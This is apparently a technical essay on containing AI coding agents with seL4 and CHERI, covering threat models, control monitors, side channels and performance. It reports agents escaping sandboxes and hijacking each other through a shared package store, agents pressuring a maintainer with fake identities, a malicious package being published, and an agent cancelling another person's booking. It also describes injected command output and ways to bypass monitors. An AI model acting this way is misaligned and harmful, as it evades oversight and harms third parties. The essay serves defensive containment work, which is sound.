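Suppose one of the downloaded packages is malicious and takes over the guest's Linux kernel. This gives the attacker control of every process, file and memory page in that virtual machine. The attacker can read and change the working copy, put a back door into the patch, and send the harness false output from any command.

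An attacker who becomes administrator of this Linux system doesn't gain a network connection. On an ordinary machine, the kernel controls the network card, so taking over the kernel is enough to reach the internet. Here the guest's kernel has no network card and no capability to the program that controls it. The attacker also can't find the login keys, since they were never in the guest.

The attacker could next try to take over the monitor by sending it malformed device requests. If this works, the attacker can use the monitor's capabilities directly, but these give access to the same broker sessions as before. The attacker can also make system calls to seL4. On 64-bit Arm, the integrity theorem limits what these calls can change, if the proof's assumptions hold. x86 has no such proof, and the escape fixed in July started from this position there.

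The attacker can mislead the model with false command output, for example by writing that the user now wants the agent to upload the repository somewhere. The model may act on this, but its reply goes to the harness, which can only send commands to a guest that the attacker already controls. This protection is lost if the user has given the harness other tools, such as access to email.

The brokers, the harness and the launcher are the more promising targets, because they hold rights that the guest lacks. They have to read messages from a hostile sender, and mishandling one could expose a login key. The attacker can also try to learn secrets from the timing of the processor's caches, an attack that seL4's proofs don't cover.

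The user should review the patch in a program outside the guest, because a compromised guest could display a harmless patch and submit a different one. Foundation's *The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026) makes a similar argument for approval prompts. Foundation has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells a separate device that displays such prompts and runs a microkernel of about 9,000 lines. The conclusion is still right, because an attacker who controls the screen can mislead the user about what they are approving.

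### Where CHERI would help

CHERI is most useful in the programs that the compromised guest would attack next. The repository broker interprets patches, the package broker handles requests and compressed archives, and the monitor emulates devices. All three do parsing, and buffer overruns are common in parsing code.

LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, shows that most of the risk would be in libraries rather than drivers. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LionsOS network driver for one small computer has 397 lines of code, while the Linux driver has 10,678. The LionsOS driver passes along the locations of network packets but can't access their contents. The code that interprets network traffic is in a library of about 16,000 lines, which LionsOS links into each program that uses the network. Another library, for network file storage,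 has about 46,000 lines.

Heiser and colleagues leave these libraries out of the trusted computing base because an attacker who takes over one controls only the program that contains it. That is reasonable for most programs, but a broker may keep a login key in the same address space as the network library, so an overrun in the library could reveal the key. CHERI would stop the overrun. Without CHERI, the designer could put the key and the library in separate domains isolated by seL4, which would require more messages between them.

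CHERI adds much less protection around the agent's own code. The agent may run any program in its guest, so it doesn't need to exploit a memory error to run code there. Compiling the guest's Linux for CHERI would block some attacks on its kernel, but the design already assumes that such an attack will succeed. CHERI could still protect the guest's tools from malicious input, such as a source file written to exploit a compiler. But the agent would need CHERI versions of those tools, and many packages come already compiled for ordinary processors.

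While the CHERI version of seL4 remains unverified, Rust brokers on the verified kernel look like the better choice for most of this code.

### How far existing platforms go

LionsOS already has many of the parts an agent sandbox needs. Heiser and colleagues call seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems", and LionsOS adds the drivers, file systems and networking that seL4 lacks. A designer lists the programs, their shared memory and their channels in one file, and a tool generates the seL4 system calls that set them up. If LionsOS has no driver for a device, it can run a Linux driver in its own small virtual machine. The seL4 website has run on LionsOS since October 2024, according to Trustworthy Systems' *LionsOS*. A payment terminal with about 3,100 lines of trusted LionsOS code is also in daily use.

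LionsOS is for embedded systems such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. Its developers say they don't yet aim to support cloud servers or smartphones, and "certainly not laptops".

Carrels, a research prototype based on LionsOS, is closer to an agent sandbox. Trustworthy Systems' *Carrels* describes a system with a fixed number of empty places for programs, called proto-containers. Carrels starts a container by loading a program into a proto-container, which becomes empty again when the program ends. Each program file contains a list of signed capabilities for the storage and network services it may use, so the same program can run with different rights at different times.

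Carrels programs must be written in C, Rust or a small version of Python, which rules out most of a coding agent's tools. Carrels can run other software on a stripped-down Linux in a virtual machine, but booting Linux limits how fast such a container can start. The project began in April 2025 with money from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Its performance results are preliminary, according to an abstract that the seL4 Foundation published for its 2026 summit.

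Sculpt OS, from Genode Labs, is a capability-based system for ordinary PCs, and its developers use it for their daily work. Every program has a parent, which gives it some of the parent's own memory and decides which services it can reach. The user can add a program at any time and choose, for instance, which folder and network connection it gets. Sculpt OS can also run Linux or Windows in a virtual machine. It has much of what an agent sandbox needs, but it normally runs on kernels without seL4's proofs. Most of its own code is in C++, which Heiser and colleagues think will prevent a complete proof for the foreseeable future.

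LionsOS can now also boot Windows and desktop versions of Linux on x86-64 processors, according to Bill Nguyen's abstract for the seL4 summit. This would let an agent work on Windows software. But seL4's proofs don't cover virtual machines on those processors, so the version that runs the most existing software has the weakest assurance.

| System | What it can start while running | Existing software | Proofs for the kernel |
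|---|---|---|---|
| LionsOS | Programs in places chosen beforehand | Linux guests; Windows on x86-64 | seL4's, but not for x86 guests |
| Carrels | Containers in a fixed number of places | Stripped-down Linux guests | seL4's |
| Sculpt OS | Any program the user adds | Linux and Windows guests | No complete proof |
| MettEagle | Containers on request | Programs adapted to L4Re | No complete proof |

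### Fixed systems and changing agents

The systems with the strongest proofs change the least while they run, but an agent's workload changes constantly. Azure SRE Agent can make hundreds of tool calls while investigating one incident, and each call starts a new process. Agents also start sub-agents and discover halfway through a task that they need another tool.

Gernot Heiser (2025) explained on the seL4 mailing list that LionsOS is static because this makes it feasible to verify a whole system fairly soon. He and his colleagues cite earlier research which found that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A system that can create any program with any rights needs a much larger specification than one whose parts are known in advance. A fixed set of parts also lets the designer reserve enough memory for each.

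Most of an agent's changes can happen inside the guest. When the agent starts a compiler, Linux creates the process from memory it already has, and seL4 isn't involved. Heiser and colleagues point out that a static system can contain a virtual machine that freely manages its own share of resources. If an agent starts ten thousand processes, seL4 still sees a single guest with five or so connections.

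Sub-agents are harder because they need separate guests with different rights. Carrels handles this with its fixed number of places. If an operator reserved eight, a ninth sub-agent would have to wait. This works well enough on a developer's own machine, but it would suit a cloud company poorly because reserved places use memory even when empty.

Even with fixed places, rights that change with each program also complicate the proof, because seL4's integrity theorem assumes a fixed policy. The operator could write a policy that gives each place the most rights it will ever have, but that policy would allow more than most tasks need. Or the operator could show again, each time a program starts, that the system matches a narrower policy. This is better for agents but requires a verified launcher, which is one reason to keep the launcher small.

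Fully dynamic systems exist, but without the same assurance. MettEagle creates a container for each request from a cloud customer and removes it afterward. Heiser's group is working on a general-purpose dynamic system for seL4, called SMOS, which he said in 2025 was in its "very early days". Speed is part of the difficulty. In another summit abstract, Guangtao Zhu reports that memory allocation on seL4 becomes slow if every request has to wait for capability operations. Zhu's solution is to do most of that work ahead of time or in the background.

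### Capabilities above the kernel

Several research groups have applied capabilities to agents in 2026 without changing the operating system. They place a monitor between the model and its tools to check each tool call. In that position, the monitor can use information that a kernel doesn't have, such as the purpose of the task.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with rights that outlast their purpose. In its example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into a second. At first the agent can use only the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, a monitor called PORTICO gives it a temporary handle, because the task's written contract lists that file as a possible extension. The handle stops working when the tests pass.

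Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all 10 runs of one test. PORTICO then refused all 10 attempts to use an expired right, and the other version allowed all 10. This mostly confirms that the mechanism works as designed. PORTICO's effect on task completion is more informative. On tasks that often needed extra files, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. Some runs failed because the contract was too narrow or the agent didn't ask for what it needed.

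In a second paper, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examines the choices within each tool call. He argues that an agent may use an error log to find out which file failed, but the log's contents shouldn't determine which tool it uses or whether a change counts as approved. His system checks the authority behind each of these choices separately. It recorded no unauthorized actions in 400 coding runs, 231 of which completed the task safely.

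Other projects deal with agents that extend themselves or delegate work. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) lets an agent write new tools and start child agents, but neither step gives it new rights over existing resources. In one evaluation, the system allowed no unauthorized effects and wrongly refused no permitted ones (0 of 119 in each case). *AgentCap* (2026) has each agent sign the rights it passes on. Before an action, a verifier follows the signatures back to the first grant and checks at every step that the rights only became narrower and that nobody has revoked them. These signatures are useful when agents run on different machines, but on a single machine seL4's own records make them unnecessary.

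These monitors depend on the layers beneath them. Santos-Grueiro excludes compromised kernels and sandbox escapes from PORTICO's threat model. Zhang assumes the host operating system and the Python interpreter can be trusted, and notes that some plug-in tools run as ordinary programs under the host's account. An agent that can run machine code could attack those lower layers and then switch the monitor off.

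After such a monitor approves the command that runs the tests, the tests may open thousands of files and try to connect to the internet without the monitor detecting it. PORTICO refuses shell commands it can't classify, or asks for approval to run them. This helps only if its classifications are correct. In the seL4 design, every file request from the guest goes through the repository broker, whichever program makes it.

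Some object that a capable enough agent will break any such system. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the agents in the Hugging Face case exploited specific mistakes, such as the package service's unrestricted requests, which known principles would have prevented. This argument is convincing for that incident but weaker for flaws that nobody has found yet. They concede that containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services. A small verified kernel removes one of the largest such services from the trusted computing base.

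Neither layer solves the problem of writing the policy. Someone has to turn "fix the date fault" into a table of capabilities. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an open problem to do this automatically with any guarantee that the result matches what the user meant. A standard table with a few changes may be good enough for a coding task, but probably not for an agent that manages someone's email and calendar.

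The two kinds of monitor would work well together. PORTICO could run in its own seL4 domain, out of the guest's reach, and decide when the agent needs the second source file. When the tests pass, it would signal the repository broker to stop serving that file. This works only if the broker serves individual files, because a broker serving a virtual disk would handle only numbered blocks of data. A compromised guest could still keep a copy of what it had already read, but it could no longer change the file in the working copy.

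## Which agent failures would remain?

Some failures would remain even if the kernel, the processor and every broker in this design worked perfectly. Capability systems can prevent many failures of isolation, in which an agent gets access that nobody granted it. They can only limit the damage from failures of authority, in which an agent does something unwanted with access it was granted. This is because a kernel enforces the rights it receives and has no way to determine whether a permitted action is wanted.

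### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australian media reported on a man who had asked his AI agent to book gym classes (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild*, 2026). He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place, apparently to test whether it could. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), nothing in the booking system prevented one user from canceling another's reservation.

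The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, uses this case to separate the two kinds of failure (CoSAI, 2026). It points out that the agent did not escape from anything. The agent's access determined which functions of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. seL4 would not have prevented the cancellation. The agent needed a connection to the gym for its task, so the user would have granted one, and the kernel would have delivered the cancellation like any other message.

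The gym's software should have refused the request. A broker on the user's side could have refused it too, by accepting only requests about the user's own bookings, but somebody would have to write that broker and know how the gym identifies a booking. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, noted in its advice on the case that the agent also couldn't undo what it had done (ASD, 2026).

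### A permitted package service

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they escaped their sandboxes through a shared package service that they were allowed to use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the agents began looking for a route to the internet around April and found one in late May, through previously unknown flaws in that service. An internal team saw an agent posting messages on the service in late May but did nothing. OpenAI acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service, but left a known flaw in the machine's Linux kernel unpatched. By July 19 the agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

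Capability isolation would have affected each stage differently:

- **Taking over the service.** It would probably have changed nothing here. The agents had permission to send requests to the service, and the flaws were in how the service handled them.
- **Reaching the internet.** On an ordinary network, a program that can connect to one outside site can often connect to many. In a capability system, the service could hold connections only to the few package sites it copies from, and the agents would have gained only those. If the operator had copied the packages in advance, the service would have needed no outside connection at all.
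- **Exchanging messages.** The agents could write to storage that other agents read. A separate copy of the service for each agent would have removed this channel.
- **Spreading inside OpenAI.** A verified kernel would have made flaws like the unpatched one much less likely, and narrower rights would have left less to find on each machine.
- **Entering Hugging Face.** OpenAI's choice of kernel could not affect this stage once the agents had a working connection. CoSAI says that a fixed database password and a reusable network key at Hugging Face made the damage worse.

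*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a restricted environment from breaking into somebody else's system. The operator's isolation can stop an agent from breaking out. But if the agent already has internet access, whether it can break into another system depends on that system's defenses, and the system's owner may not know that the agent exists.

### A virtual machine with the whole disk attached

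Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could run in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The user connected a folder for it to work on, but the virtual machine had write access to the Mac's entire file system, and only its Linux kernel kept the agent away from the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux flaw to gain administrator rights in the virtual machine, which let the agent read and change files all over the Mac, including login keys. The researchers estimated that this had exposed about 500,000 users.

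The boundary between the virtual machine and the Mac worked as the product's designers had configured it. In a capability design, a file broker outside the guest would hold the user's files and give the guest a session for the connected folder only. Administrator rights in the guest would not extend that access. If the user connected a second folder, the broker could add it without exposing any others. However, a designer could also give the guest a capability to the whole disk, and seL4 would enforce that grant in the same way.

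Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, according to The Next Web. The next version ran in the cloud by default, which protects the Mac's files, but people who run the agent locally still have to tighten the settings themselves.

The Cowork case shows that the line between isolation and authority depends on whose intentions count. CoSAI describes two incidents with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model as containment failures because the model reached systems it shouldn't have. In one of them, the model broke no barrier, but had internet access it had been told it didn't have, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other. A capability system would have required someone to grant that connection explicitly, which would have made the mistake easier to find before the agent started, but the kernel couldn't have detected that the grant was a mistake.

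### What a kernel has no information about

Messages to a remote service are the most common example. A kernel handles a cancellation and a booking alike, as bytes sent to a permitted destination, and encryption usually hides the text. A broker that can interpret the service's requests can distinguish the two. CoSAI recommends that each permission specify the actor, action, resource and conditions. This works for a booking service with a few functions, but it's much harder for email, where nearly all the consequences depend on the text. Even a connection to the model can carry traffic the operator doesn't expect. CoSAI reports tests in which agents used that connection, the only one they had, to reach other parts of the internet.

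Credentials cause a related problem, because a remote service normally accepts a valid password or token from anyone. Brokers can keep the operator's credentials away from an agent, but they can't stop it from using credentials it finds or guesses elsewhere unless they also control where it can send them. Green reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's internal messages. In Anthropic's incidents, according to the company's account quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the model got into real organizations partly by exploiting weak passwords. A broad credential is just as dangerous when the agent holds it legitimately, because the operator's kernel can limit who may use it but not what the remote service allows its holder to do.

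An agent can also persuade people to do what it can't do itself. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by the UK AI Security Institute on 122 runs of one security test. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. According to CoSAI, it created two fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Without internet access, the agent couldn't have written to the maintainer. But if its task had required such messages, no kernel could have distinguished an honest request from a dishonest one.

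Finally, people may run what an agent produces. After the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. CoSAI reports that within an hour it had run on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them. The same could happen with a patch from the sandbox in the previous section. Once the user accepts the patch and runs the program, the agent's code runs on the user's machine with the user's rights. Testing the program in another sandbox first would help only if the code misbehaves during the test.

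### Timing channels

Other failures come from hardware behavior beneath the kernel that the proofs leave out. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast caches. When two programs take turns on one processor, each pushes some of the other's data out of the cache. A program can therefore time its own memory accesses to learn which parts of memory the other program used.

Researchers at Trustworthy Systems have developed a defense called time protection, first published in 2019. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains its three measures:

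1. **Partition.** The kernel divides the larger cache, which lies outside the processor core, so that each program has its own part.
2. **Flush.** When the kernel switches between programs, it resets the small caches and other hidden state inside the core to fixed contents.
3. **Pad.** The kernel then waits until a fixed amount of time has passed. Without this step, the next program could learn something from how long the flush took.

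The seL4 researchers have tested time protection on Arm and x86 processors. They have also ported it to RISC-V, with extra hardware support. Sison's July 2026 talk was about how to verify that it works.

Sison concludes that when programs share memory, the kernel must also be able to flush selected parts of the larger cache. Suppose a program with internet access downloads web pages into shared memory, and a guest that holds secrets reads them there. Data should flow only toward the guest. But the guest's reads can push other data out of the cache, and the downloader can detect this later from its own access times. A single page of memory covers many cache entries, so the guest can use them to send a message. If the guest is also allowed to write to the memory, even erasing it leaves a trace.

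How much this matters for an agent depends on who could receive the signal. In the sandbox described earlier, only trusted brokers have outside connections, so a guest trying to leak the repository this way would have no accomplice to pass it on. The more serious danger is that the guest could work out a login key by timing a broker's activity. Time protection helps when the two take turns on the same core, but not when they run simultaneously on different cores and compete for access to memory. It also doesn't limit what a remote service can learn from when requests arrive. An operator can avoid the cross-core problem by running brokers that hold valuable keys on a separate machine.

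### Rowhammer

seL4's proofs don't cover Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory without any forbidden access that the kernel or processor could detect. On seL4, a flipped bit in the tables that control a guest's memory could give the guest access to a page that isn't its own. On CHERI, a flipped bit in the stored tags might turn ordinary data into a valid capability.

The layout of memory affects the risk. In the earlier design, the launcher creates both the guest's memory and the kernel's records about the guest from one region. This makes cleanup easy but could put the two in neighboring rows of a memory chip. The launcher could instead use separate regions with a gap between them. Error-correcting memory also makes attacks harder, but neither measure is proven to prevent them.

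### Devices that access memory directly

Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors can read and write memory without going through the processor. This saves time, but it bypasses the checks that both seL4 and CHERI rely on. An attacker who takes over a driver, the program that controls a device, may be able to make the device copy a broker's login key or overwrite the kernel.

The usual defense is an IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory. It translates the addresses a device uses, using tables that the kernel controls, much as page tables do for programs. Even a hijacked driver can then make its device access only the memory that the kernel has assigned to that device.

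An IOMMU works with whole pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. The processor's own page tables have the same limitation, which matters when a program needs to control a device directly. *CAPIO* (Doku, Laughton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmless status register, which a program reads to learn a device's state, on the same page as a register that could direct the device to any part of memory. Page tables can give the program access to both registers or neither, but not to the status register alone.

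CAPIO uses CHERI to expose only the safe device registers. A file lists the ranges of registers that a program may use, and the kernel gives the program a capability for each range. Doku and colleagues built this on Arm's Morello prototype for an ordinary Intel network card. They assume that the program may be hostile and run arbitrary code, which suits an agent well, but they trust the kernel. CAPIO limits how a program can use a device, so it complements an IOMMU, which limits the memory that the device can access.

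CHERI works only with hardware that follows its rules, because a device that could write tags to memory could make its own capabilities. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) describes a proposal called CapChecker for devices that might not follow them, such as an accelerator (a chip for graphics or AI calculations) from an outside supplier. CapChecker surrounds the device and keeps a list of the capabilities that the device may use. The device can refer to an entry but can't change it, just as a program refers to a list in the kernel.

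The list has a fixed size, so Stark and colleagues also propose a third design, in which the device holds the capability itself and a cryptographic code replaces the tag. Several capabilities can depend on one secret key, and deleting the key revokes all of them.

| | CHERI | CapChecker | Cryptographic capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against forgery | Hidden tag | Device can't write to the list | Cryptographic code |
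| Number of capabilities | Practically unlimited | Limited by the list | Practically unlimited |
| Revocation | Find every copy | Delete the list entry | Delete the key |
| Suits untrusted devices | No | Yes | Yes |

Most coding agents don't need direct access to an accelerator, because their model runs elsewhere. An agent that trains or tests AI models does need it, so containment must also cover the accelerator, its driver and its memory access.

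### Can sandboxing be enough?

The incidents of 2026 started a dispute over how much sandboxing can achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe two camps in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Many security practitioners think the AI companies neglected basic precautions. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". Many AI safety researchers instead consider the incidents a failure of alignment, meaning the models' aims differ from what people want. They expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

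Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They would put additional money into control before alignment, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up.

Some of the more pessimistic statements are narrower than they sound. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says that this "won't work", but he cites a Trail of Bits trial of off-the-shelf virtual machines. Trail of Bits blamed the amount of code open to attack, which is a reason to use a smaller trusted computing base, such as seL4's.

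Green raises a problem that a smaller trusted computing base wouldn't solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in the shared package store. Personal assistants could pass on instructions the same way through email, chat and shared documents. A message that hijacks one assistant and makes it forward the message to others would be a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Green says that OpenAI has shown that models will pass on such messages, though nobody has yet seen an attack of this kind outside a laboratory.

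Such a worm could spread even if every sandbox worked perfectly. The package store was an unnecessary channel that OpenAI should have closed, but an assistant that can't read or send email isn't much use.

The two sides seem to have different agents in mind. An agent in a security test needs its test environment and a way to return an answer, so an operator can remove nearly everything else. Strong isolation could be nearly enough for that agent, if people treat its answers with care. An agent that handles someone's correspondence has to exchange messages with strangers, so sandboxing can't be enough for it, however good the kernel is.

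Detection is also a weakness. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to notice a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and CoSAI notes that the affected organizations hadn't noticed anything either. Brokers could help by recording every request they refuse, but in the gym case no request was refused.

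### Smaller grants

The best reply to these objections is that an operator doesn't have to judge an agent's intentions to limit the damage it can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause. Training and monitoring mainly reduce the likelihood, while capabilities reduce the possible damage. Let G be the set of rights that an agent holds and worst(G) the greatest harm that it could do with them. Then

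G′ ⊆ G ⇒ worst(G′) ≤ worst(G)

Removing rights from an agent can never make the worst possible outcome worse, whether the agent is helpful, mistaken or hostile. If the gym agent could have changed only its user's bookings, the worst outcome would have been losing those bookings. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, likewise advises security teams to focus on what agents can access.

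The inequality doesn't give the size of the worst case. An operator can estimate it fairly well for a right to edit one folder. The worst case for a right to send messages to people or other agents has no obvious limit, because the harm depends on what the recipients do. Small grants can also add up. OpenAI's agents divided the work of their attack among themselves, so an operator has to consider what all the agents could do together.

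Operators are also constantly tempted to grant agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and its developers are more productive as a result. An operator who grants that much can still have a broker require a person's approval before the few actions that nobody can reverse, such as removing a stranger from a waiting list.

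## How much speed and memory would it cost?

Someone using a single coding agent would hardly notice the time seL4 takes to pass messages, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model and the compiler. Two other slowdowns could be much larger. seL4's proofs cover only one processor core, and a large build would take longer on a single core. Morello, the CHERI chip that researchers have measured most, runs some programs much more slowly than an ordinary processor would. Memory matters more to a cloud company that runs thousands of agents on one server.

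### Messages on seL4

A Linux program reads a file by making one system call. On seL4, a program sends a request message to a file server and waits for a reply message, so the processor enters and leaves the kernel twice, once for each message. In 2019, Zeyu Mi and colleagues timed this round trip for three microkernels on an Intel Skylake processor. Trustworthy Systems compares their results with 790 cycles, the minimum the processor needs for the switches alone.

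| Kernel | Cycles per round trip | Cycles above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 986 | 196 |
| Fiasco.OC (now L4Re) | 2,717 | 1,927 |
| Zircon (Fuchsia's kernel) | 8,157 | 7,367 |

At 3 GHz, 986 cycles take about a third of a microsecond. But fast messages don't guarantee a fast system, and neither this figure nor the tests of EROS show whether a whole system would be fast. LionsOS, the operating system built on seL4, allows a better comparison.

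Heiser and colleagues sent network packets to a computer at an increasing rate, and a program on it sent each packet straight back. LionsOS switches between programs 14 times for each packet and Linux only twice, so this test should expose the cost of dividing a system into many parts. With everything on one core, the results were:

| Computer | LionsOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Small Arm board at 1 GHz, 1 Gb/s network | Full 1 Gb/s, using about 64% of the core | About 500 Mb/s, using all of it |
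| Intel Xeon at 3.3 GHz, 10 Gb/s network | Full 10 Gb/s, using about 80% of the core | About 4 Gb/s, using all of it |

On the Arm board, LionsOS also returned packets three to ten times sooner. The team then slowed every seL4 system call to imitate Fiasco and Zircon. LionsOS still handled the full load, though only barely with Zircon's delays, so its advantage seems to come mostly from simple network code rather than fast messages.

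LionsOS's developers chose this test, and Linux's network code has to serve many more purposes than theirs. Linux was faster at reading more than five small files, a test closer to a coding agent's work because a build may open thousands of files. LionsOS was slower because it doesn't keep directory entries in memory, but in the sandbox described earlier, the guest's own Linux could keep those entries in memory.

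A Linux guest needs memory for its own kernel and basic programs. In Heiser and colleagues' tests, a small standard Linux guest used 70 MiB, and one they had trimmed to run a single storage driver used 12 MiB. Compilers need much more, but they would on any system. The guest's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, so most of the slowdown comes from using devices and translating memory addresses twice. There is no well-known measurement of a compiler running in a Linux guest on seL4.

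The unverified multicore version of seL4 uses a single lock, so only one core at a time can do most kernel work. Guangtao Zhu reports in a 2026 poster abstract, published by the seL4 Foundation, that this lock can add around 50 percent to the time critical operations take. The percentage is high because the operations are so short. For a message round trip, the lock would add about 0.16 microseconds at 3 GHz.

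Zhu's alternative is the multikernel, which runs separate copies of seL4 that need no lock. Messages between cores would still take a lot of processor time. On the Xeon, LionsOS used almost twice as much processor time when Heiser and colleagues spread it over several cores.

### CHERI's cost and Morello's

*Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) tested 20 programs on Morello. Some lost almost no speed, while the worst affected took 1.65 times as long as its ordinary version. Programs that follow many pointers slowed down the most. A 64-byte cache line holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so these programs fetch data from slower memory more often.

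An October 2026 study of databases found an equally wide range. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, got four of six systems to run fully on CHERI:

| Database | Slowdown on Morello | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 5% | Up to 66% |
| LevelDB | 53% in memory, 48% with data on disk | Up to 66% |
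| SQLite | None that they could measure | Negligible |
| LadyBugDB | Negligible | Negligible |

The reported penalty for CHERI is 20 to 60 percent, but only LevelDB is in that range. LevelDB keeps new entries in a structure full of pointers, which CHERI represents as capabilities, and Morello stores pairs of capabilities at half the speed of pairs of ordinary numbers. Single operations can slow down far more than whole programs. In the worst case, passing an item through a shared queue took more than nine times as long.

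Memory use also depends on how much of a program's data consists of pointers. A list entry with one 8-byte number and one 8-byte pointer takes 16 bytes on an ordinary processor but 32 on CHERI, because the pointer doubles in size and must start at an address that is a multiple of 16. Text and tables of numbers don't grow, because they contain no pointers.

It would be wrong to attribute all of these slowdowns to CHERI, because Arm had only 12 months to add capabilities to an existing processor design. CTSRD-CHERI's *Dynamic performance*, from the research project behind CHERI, warns that raw Morello timings are not a good predictor for a later commercial chip. Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, therefore tried to separate the two costs. They loaded modified versions of the Morello design onto programmable chips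 and ran SPECint 2006, a standard set of test programs. CTSRD-CHERI's *Initial results* lists the average slowdown after each change:

| Version | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built | 28.0% |
| Compiled code that avoids a weakness in branch prediction | 15.0% |
| Also a hardware fix for slow stores | 7.4% |
| Also larger queues for pending stores | 5.7% |
| Estimate for an optimized design | 1.8–3.0% |

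The biggest improvement came from changing how programs jump between libraries. Each jump normally changes the bounds of the code that the program may run, and Morello stalls because it can't predict those bounds. The researchers avoided the stalls by compiling the code so that jumps leave the bounds unchanged. CTSRD-CHERI's *ABIs, code generation, and compilation* cautions that this deliberately reduces protection and is only for performance studies. A future chip would have to predict the bounds to get the same speed with full protection.

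The estimate of 1.8 to 3 percent is therefore a projection, and SPECint covers a fairly narrow range of work. The team also used reduced inputs, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *Caveats*, although larger inputs on the real chip gave smaller slowdowns. In a presentation, Grisenthwaite (2022) of Arm put the general overhead at 0 to 5 percent, and higher for some programs that use many pointers.

More recent work on RISC-V processors is broadly consistent with a slowdown of a few percent. Woodruff (2026), in *CVA6 CHERI Performance*, reports that a small open-source core completed 1.09 instructions per cycle without CHERI and 1.02 with it, about 6 percent fewer. The difference in running time could be larger or smaller, because the two versions may need different numbers of instructions to do the same work.

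Some of the remaining slowdown comes from software that nobody has tuned yet. *CHERI performance* (Shaw, 2026) describes a new version of the function that finds the length of a string. On long strings, it ran six times as fast as the old version on Codasip's X730, a commercial CHERI processor design. The new version also uses RISC-V instructions that would speed up ordinary code, so it narrows the gap between CHERI and ordinary code by less than a factor of six.

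Chip area is harder to estimate. A CHERI processor needs wider registers, circuits for checking bounds and a way to store tags. Woodruff's team saved area by giving its core one unit for capability operations instead of two, but his presentation doesn't include a figure for the area. No widely cited figure seems to exist for a server-class CHERI processor either.

### Revocation and compartments

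Protecting freed memory costs extra. Suppose a program has H bytes of memory to search for old capabilities and frees F bytes per second, and the system starts a sweep whenever Q bytes are in quarantine. It then has to search

F × H / Q bytes per second

With 1 GB of memory, 250 MB freed per second and a quarantine of 250 MB, the system searches 1 GB every second. Doubling the quarantine halves this work but keeps up to 500 MB out of use. A compiler process that exits after a second or two may never fill its quarantine, so it might avoid these searches altogether, but a broker that runs for weeks can't avoid them.

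Gülmez and colleagues found that PICASSO, which sweeps much less often, slowed standard tests by an average of about 5 percent compared with a CHERI processor without it. It slowed SQLite, the database PostgreSQL and the communication library gRPC by an average of 3 to 8 percent.

CHERI might save time when switching between compartments, because it can avoid the kernel. Grisenthwaite cites early tests on programmable chips in which CHERI reduced the overhead of exchanging messages by up to 90 percent, compared with methods that rely on page tables. He calls the improvement "orders-of-magnitude" on his slide, but a 90 percent reduction is at most a factor of ten. The advantage over seL4 might be smaller, because seL4's messages are already fast.

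*Enabling Security on the Edge* reports minimal overhead from dividing a network stack into compartments on Morello. However, the tests used a 1 Gb/s network card, and a slow connection can hide extra work by the processor. The software also checks the card constantly, which keeps the processor busy whether or not the compartments add work.

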